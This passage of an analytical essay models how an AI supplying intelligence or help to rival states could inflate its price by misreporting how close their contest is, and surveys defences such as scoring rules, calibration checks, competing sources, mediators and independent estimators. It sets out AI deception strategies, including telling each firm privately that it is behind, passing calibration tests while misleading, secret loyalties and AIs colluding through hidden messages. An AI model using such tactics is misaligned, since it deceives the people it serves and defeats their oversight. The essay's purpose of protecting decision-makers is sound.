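Later models differ on whether a close race has to be reckless. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and the harm they fear from a catastrophe is not too great. If they fear enough harm, both pause even when level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other side races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how much harm they believe a catastrophe would do. A report that the race is close would therefore have little effect on two governments that are already frightened of the technology.

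*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and it deters nobody however large it is. The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. If the other side will deploy anyway, a player gains no safety by waiting.

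*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, "pacing" is stable and racing no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

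Two level firms that start at the edge of safety gain more from pacing than from racing forever if

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth in profit

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. This version assumes that the risk is constant once the firms pass the safe level. If racing raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and g is 0.6, the dividing line is a risk of 4 percent a year.

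Under pacing, evenly matched firms both pause unless they are already too far beyond the safe level, while a firm that is behind always races to catch up. So an AI that wanted to break the truce should privately tell each firm that it has fallen behind, rather than tell them that they are even. This would be easier if the firms kept their best models secret, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when there is a delay before the capabilities of such models become visible.

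Enmity also changes which report is most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if enmity between the rivals is only moderate, the trailing side does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising the same research, note that when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous.

Governments may leave some of these choices to models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared frontier language models with people in a simple AI race and found that the models followed more extreme policies. In the two-player version, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the game has a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Unsafe development always gives a higher payoff in the current round but raises the risk of a setback that only the winner bears. The experiment varied the size of that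 risk but not what the players heard about the gap between them, so it cannot show whether a false report of closeness would have changed their choices.

### One model, separate copies, or a model on one side

A single model that served both rivals and retained what each had told it would be in the strongest position. It would have better information about the real gap between them than either rival, and could give each a different account of it. It could also credibly threaten to favour the other side. But a government that knew this would hesitate to share its secrets with the model. In practice, providers usually run a model as many separate copies, and a copy working for one customer has no access to what other customers have typed.

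Separate copies cannot coordinate what they tell their customers, but their shared training gives them the same habits. Whether this raises the price depends on the habit. Exaggerating the strength of each customer's rival is, on its own, a poor way to raise it. Suppose the real gap in the logistic contest is 2, where leverage is about 22, and each copy overstates the strength of its customer's rival by 1 unit. The leader then thinks it is ahead by 1 and values help at 38, while the trailing side thinks it is behind by 3 and values help at only 10. In open bidding, the leader gets the help for a little over 10, less than half of what both would have bid if they had known the real gap.

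Excessive hedging would work better. If each copy reports every gap as half its real size, both rivals think the gap is 1 and bid up to 38. This would happen even if the copies had no information about each other and no aim beyond avoiding a confident mistake. A cautious adviser could therefore raise the price of help by accident if it called too many contests close.

A model that serves only one side can only threaten to stay neutral, so when the sides are evenly matched it has half the leverage of a swing player that could join either. Its best strategy is to tell its customer that the customer is narrowly losing, as the campaign emails did.

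All three arrangements would change if the AI had a secret loyalty. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Copies that appeared to serve opposite sides might then all serve the same third party.

### Whether AIs would side with people or with each other

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with human interests, would side with one of two human rivals or with each other against both.

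Those who expect the AIs to work together argue that AIs could communicate with each other faster and more fully than with people, perhaps through messages hidden in ordinary text. Advanced AIs might also reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do without any message. On this view, people who tried to play the AIs off against each other would be like a small tribe trying to do the same to two colonial powers that understand each other far better than the tribe understands either.

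Others reply that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some of the peoples caught between them did better than others by choosing the right ally. AIs with different goals have no natural loyalty to each other, and one that sided with people could expose the rest. People can also offer payments that courts will enforce, whereas AIs plotting to seize power would have to rely on each other's promises. If an AI wanted only a modest amount of resources, people could satisfy it without giving up much.

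Goldstein gives a reason to doubt deals with people as well. AI capabilities keep growing, so the terms an AI accepts this year may look poor to it next year, when it is stronger. Bargains between AIs have the same problem if the AIs grow at different rates. The argument for combination seems to need much more capable AIs than the argument for a swing player, because AIs that combined would have to do without human support altogether. As long as people can retrain a model or switch it off, it has more reason to look for a human patron.

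If the copies did combine, the two governments would gain very little from their bids, because the copies could withdraw their help from both at the same moment.

### Why a model might not try, or might gain little

A long deception requires stable aims, and current models' behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to encourage attacks, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept a unit in place fell from 59 to 24 percent. Some models also changed their strategy greatly against stronger opponents. A player whose boldness depends this much on wording is unlikely to pursue a private plan across thousands of separate reports. This is evidence against deliberate scheming by present models, but training could still have built a bias into every copy.

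A model with aims might also prefer to back the likely winner, if it gets a reward of its own when its side wins. In an even logistic contest, it can sell its help for 46 and has a 73 percent chance of being on the winning side. If the leader is 4 units ahead, the model can charge the leader only 4 but has a 99 percent chance of winning. The one-sided contest is the better choice if the reward is above about 160, or 1.6 times what victory is worth to either rival. This is a reason not to make the rivals equal in fact, but the model could still lie about the gap. It could then charge the leader 46 and still be almost sure to win, though the easy victory might make the leader suspicious.

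The most practical limit is that the AI can be replaced. Suppose a model adds 1 unit of strength, and whichever rival fails to get it can buy another model that adds 0.8. If the rivals are evenly matched, the better model gives the side that gets it an advantage of only 0.2 units, and its leverage falls from 46 to 10. Exaggerating how close the rivals are cannot raise the price much above that, because they are already level.

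The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 tested how replaceable one supplier was. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Olson wrote that removing it would take months. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month they heard that they could ignore the order for the time being, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, and its officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it.

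Meanwhile, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, the department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic kept its place longest where its model Mythos could do something the others could not, and the officials said this ability was the reason, not anything it had told them about a rival.

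## What protects rivals from a distorted estimate

A rival that can replace its supplier can keep the price down, but it still needs to know whether the supplier's estimate is right. The obvious check is to compare the estimate with what later happens.

### Checking estimates against results

Suppose the leader is 4 units ahead in the logistic contest, which gives it a 98 percent chance of winning, but the supplier says 50 percent. A win for the leader is 1.96 times as likely under the true estimate as under the false one (0.98/0.50), and five independent wins are about 29 times as likely. A single defeat would almost cancel the evidence from those five wins, because it is 25 times as likely under the false estimate. But at the true odds, only about one in ten runs of five contests would include a defeat.

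Smaller distortions take much longer to expose. A model that reports a gap of 2 as a gap of 1 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning instead of 88 percent. This error raises the price of help from 22 to 38, but rivals would need about 50 contests, on average, to build up the same 29 to 1 evidence against the model.

Rivals rarely fight 50 comparable wars. If they fight one decisive war, a leader that began undecided between the two estimates would be only 66 percent sure afterward that the supplier was wrong, and it would already have paid. If the rivals settle, they have no result to check. They could ask for smaller forecasts along the way, such as whether a town will hold out until spring, but a supplier could answer those honestly and distort only the estimate that sets its price.

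Even a long record can mislead. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this test with a place where each day has an 80 percent chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 80 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who says only 60 or 40 percent can also pass, by saying 60 after two wet days for every dry one and 40 after two dry days for every wet one. Forecasts of 100 and 0 fail because the chance of rain is never above 80 percent or below 20.

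A supplier could exploit this by saying "50 percent" about every war, if its customer had a 98 percent chance of winning in half of them and a 2 percent chance in the rest. Its record would be perfect, but a customer that took "50 percent" to mean that the sides were evenly matched would pay up to 46 for help worth 4.

Calibration can give a swing player credibility it otherwise lacks. Jain and Perchet prove that if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an informed forecaster can earn as much in the long run as a sender bound to a known rule. In the earlier example with a fixed fee of 30, the best rule was hard to trust without a binding promise. If the rivals learn after each contest whether it was close, the swing player can build trust through its record. It announces "a 61.5 percent chance that the contest is close" 65 percent of the time, and the contest is close in 61.5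 percent of those cases. The swing player earns an average of 19.5 per contest, and the rival still gains nothing.

Any tolerance for error in the test makes this worse. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a self-interested forecaster should use a small permitted error when its customer takes forecasts at face value. If the test permits an average error of two percentage points, the swing player could make its announcement 68 percent of the time and earn 20.5. The rival would lose about 0.8 per contest on average.

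Calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts without knowing how events arise.

### Paying for accuracy

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to its forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster can expect no higher payment than it gets by reporting what it believes. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give this common example:

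payment = 100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the leader's true chance is 98 percent, an honest report earns about 98 on average and a report of 50 percent earns 75. The lie costs the forecaster 23.

That would deter somebody with no other interest in the answer. But a swing player would still lie, because persuading the rivals that they are level raises its price from 4 to 46. To stop it, the rivals would have to raise the top payment from 100 to about 180, which is more than the prize is worth. Smaller lies would be profitable even then. The cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain in price from a small lie is roughly proportional to its size, so some shading is always profitable. At the original payments, a 10-point lie costs 1 and a 1-point lie costs only 0.01.

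*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this problem using the example of a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to expect rain. Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, so that the payment and the interest together act as a proper scoring rule.

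The simplest protection is to fix the price of help before anybody sees the estimate. If a rival agrees to pay 20.9 whatever the gap turns out to be, the swing player gains nothing by distorting the estimate, and a small scoring payment is enough to make an honest estimate its best choice. But it is difficult to hold both parties to the agreement. A rival that learns the contest is one-sided will owe 20.9 for help worth 4, and in a close contest the swing player will want to reopen the bidding.

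The payment also has to match the forecaster's real interest. Boutilier finds that a decision-maker who doesn't know this interest exactly cannot guarantee a truthful forecast, but if the uncertainty is limited, so is the distortion. Neither prince could easily have calculated what a given message was worth to Saint-Pol.

Scoring rules alone can also make contests look closer. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success. Reporting 75 percent earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, while reporting 50 percent earns 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50 percent. An analyst who believes the leader has a 98 percent chance of winning also has a reason to report a closer contest, because an honest report would earn only 4 if the leader lost.

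A customer that knows how risk-averse the analyst is can adjust the payments so that the analyst reports honestly again. Without that knowledge, it can learn much less. Liu and Saona show that, apart from special payments for reports of certainty, rules that work for every degree of this kind of risk aversion can reward the analyst only for naming the likelier winner, so the customer learns who is ahead but not by how much. One solution they cite is to pay the analyst in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in varying sums of money.

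A forecast of a war may also change the war. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers act on the prediction, so the AI can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, and the highest-scoring forecast is generally not the accurate one. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired. No such rules exist for three or more outcomes, and a quarrel can have three, because either side may win or the two may settle.

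Rivals can partly avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each action they might take. For example, a leader could ask for its chance of winning if it attacks now, and its chance if it doubles its army first. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that an accurate forecast then exists, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. But the leader will take only one of these actions, so only one of the answers will be tested. The paper also proves that ordinary scoring rules still fail to guarantee honesty.

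### Consulting more than one source

A second source helps most if it wants the opposite of the first. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders whose interests are exactly opposed and who each choose an experiment whose full results the receiver will see. Any sender can reveal everything, so none will accept less than full disclosure would give it. Since one sender's gain is another's loss, none can get more either. The paper finds that this almost always leads the senders to reveal the whole truth.

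With the fixed fee of 30, an opponent of this kind would cut the swing player's average income from 19.5 to 12 and leave the rival with a gain of 6.5. Under open bidding, rivals who discount reports correctly do not overpay even without competition, so competition cannot lower their average price.

The opposed sources also need to be able to investigate the same things. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe two drug companies whose products each have a 20 percent chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if its chance is above 50 percent. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works or say nothing:

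| | Share of customers for company 1 | Share for company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal information, so competition in this case reduces what customers learn. If each company could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is certain not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender alone could reveal as much as all of them together.

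Two intelligence suppliers that each watch one army would fail that condition. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) offers a remedy for cases where each sender sees only part of the truth. The receiver can make full honesty an equilibrium by committing in advance to a policy for acting on the reports, sometimes choosing at random. But it must then follow that policy even when a different decision looks better.

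A rival's protection also depends on whether it hears its sources together or in turn. Li and Norman (2021) find in *Sequential persuasion* that hearing sources in turn never yields more information than hearing them at once. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing sources who spoke in turn revealed more than a single source did, but not everything.

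A decision maker with two experts can do better by listening to only one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) considers a policymaker deciding on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad, advised by two experts who almost certainly want it adopted either way. If the policymaker hears both, it may decide correctly little more than half the time. If it inspects their reporting rules and then consults only the expert with the better rule, it decides correctly every time, because each expert can get itself chosen by revealing slightly more of the truth than the other. This requires some chance, however small, that each expert shares the policymaker's interest. If that chance is zero and the experts want exactly the same thing, two are hardly better than one.

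*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a person served by several AIs with different faults. Its main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to the user's goal. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AIs, each of which has the goal of curing patients but also favours one company's drugs. If every company has an AI, the biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, a user who evaluates the AIs and then relies on the best one does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. The shortfall is at most twice the gap between the weighted average and the user's goal.

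They also tested whether an average of several judgments can be better than the individual judgments. They reworded a prompt to make up to 100 AI personas and compared their judgments with a target on ethical scenarios and films. The best weighted combination matched the target much better than any single persona did. The film test used people's ratings as the target, but the ethics test used a language model following the original prompt, so it could not detect an error shared by the personas and that model.

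Shared errors are the main danger when several AI models estimate the same balance. Suppose ten models are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 3 points. If half the variance of each error comes from shared training, the average will typically be wrong by about 7 points, and adding more models will hardly improve it. If all ten have learned to judge contests to be closer than they are, averaging won't remove that bias, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The Admiralty's informants shared an error of this kind in 1909.

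*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users, assuming that each has at least one provider with a suitable interest in what that user does. This guarantee would not cover a trailing side that no provider cares about.

### What the rivals can do for themselves

The leader loses the most from a false report that the rivals are evenly matched, so it has the strongest reason to refute it. In the earlier bargain over a prize of 100, such a report cut the leader's share from 90 to 50. The leader could benefit from refuting the report even if it had to disclose quite damaging secrets to do so. If the disclosure reduced its real chance of winning from 90 to 60 percent, it could still expect a share of about 60 instead of 50.

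But not every strength can be proved, and a claim without proof sounds like a bluff, as Japan's would have in 1904. The leader may also hope that somebody else will provide the proof. Kartik and colleagues show that when a source loses something by disclosing evidence, it discloses less if it expects others to inform the receiver anyway. Adding a source can then leave the receiver worse off. When sources instead lose by concealing evidence, for instance because auditors punish it, an extra source makes the others disclose more. Rivals therefore gain more from penalties for hiding evidence than from inviting more reports.

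The rivals can also compare what the swing player has told each of them, which would expose contradictory private reports. If the swing player signed its reports, they would be harder to forge, though either rival could still withhold a report that made it look weak. Comparing reports doesn't help if the swing player publicly gives both rivals the same false estimate.

More ambitiously, the rivals could agree to exclude the swing player, which would spare both the cost of bidding. But if they are evenly matched and one keeps the agreement, the other can gain up to 23 by secretly hiring the swing player at a low price. To deter this, each would have to deposit more than 23 with someone both trusted and forfeit the deposit if it cheated. Someone would also have to detect the cheating. Suspicion alone undid the agreement against Saint-Pol in 1474.

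### Whether to believe a mediator

Enemies who cannot trust each other often turn to a mediator. According to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite, third parties mediated in 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 1996. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that impartiality can make a mediator's advice less believable. A mediator that only wants to prevent war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not this is true. Kydd concludes that a rival will believe advice to make concessions only from a mediator that is effectively on its side.

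The earlier example of the uncertain leader, which offers 40 only if it believes the contest is close, shows why. A friend of the leader will report honestly, because the truth is worth 40 to the leader in a one-sided contest and 20 in a close one. A friend of the trailing side will always say "close", because its friend gains 40 from this in a one-sided contest and loses nothing in a close one. A mediator that cares only about peace also has no reason to say anything else, since an offer of 40 always prevents war. The leader should therefore give little weight to "close" from the trailing side's friend, the mediator, or a swing player that profits from saying it.

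A friend's advice can matter a great deal. Kydd suggests that Argentina would presumably not have started the Falklands crisis if it had known that Britain would fight. But a friend of one side may be useless to the other. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers a mediator trying to build trust between two parties in a single round of dealings. The mediator is credible only if it cares about the issue and not just about cooperation, has moderate preferences rather than a strong bias towards one side, and does not find conflict too costly. These conditions assume that the mediator places no value on honesty itself, but one that expects more work may want to protect its reputation.

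A mediator also needs an independent source of information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?*, studied mediators who know only what the disputants tell them. The disputants have the same reason to lie to the mediator as to each other, so mediation achieves nothing they could not achieve by talking directly, whatever the mediator's bias. Fey and Ramsay tested this on efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, and found that passing on information had no effect when the mediator had no independent source. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) found that mediators' diplomatic knowledge of the disputants mattered significantly for peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

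Mediators can give only limited protection. A third party with its own satellites can tell the rivals something new, but they will have trouble checking the information. If the third party can also send troops or weapons, it is itself a swing player.

### Separating the estimate from the help

The rivals could buy their estimate from someone who has no help to sell. That person would lack the interest in distorting the estimate that defeats ordinary scoring rules, so nobody would need to calculate how large that interest is. The rivals could also use the estimate to check the swing player's claims. Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information reduces the gain from falsifying evidence, because the receiver is more likely to correct a false impression.

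How much a rival should pay for an honest estimate depends on how readily it would otherwise believe the swing player. A rival that would believe a swing player that always said "close" would save about 25 per contest by using honest estimates. With the fixed fee of 30, honest estimates would be worth 6.5 to a rival that reasons correctly. In open bidding, a rival that reasons correctly would save nothing on the price of help, though a better estimate might still prevent a war.

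Separation has to cover ownership and future contracts as well as job titles. In 1909 the Admiralty was wary of Mulliner but trusted a director of Vickers, which had a similar interest. An independent agency could have its own reasons to exaggerate how close the rivals are. It might want a stalemate, or fear that customers would stop paying for estimates of a contest with an obvious winner. A budget fixed for several years would reduce that fear but not the desire for a stalemate.

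If an AI system estimates the balance, the minimum safeguard would be to keep it separate from any system that gains more work, access or computing power when the contest looks close. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a design called *oracle AI*, which would make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. Two copies of one model would not be separate enough. Two models from the same company might differ more, but the company would still profit from both.

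The hardest drawback to avoid is that an agency that helps nobody knows less. It may never see an army from the inside, the way Britain saw its ally Japan's army before 1904. It also cannot say which side the swing player will join, which the swing player itself may not have decided yet.
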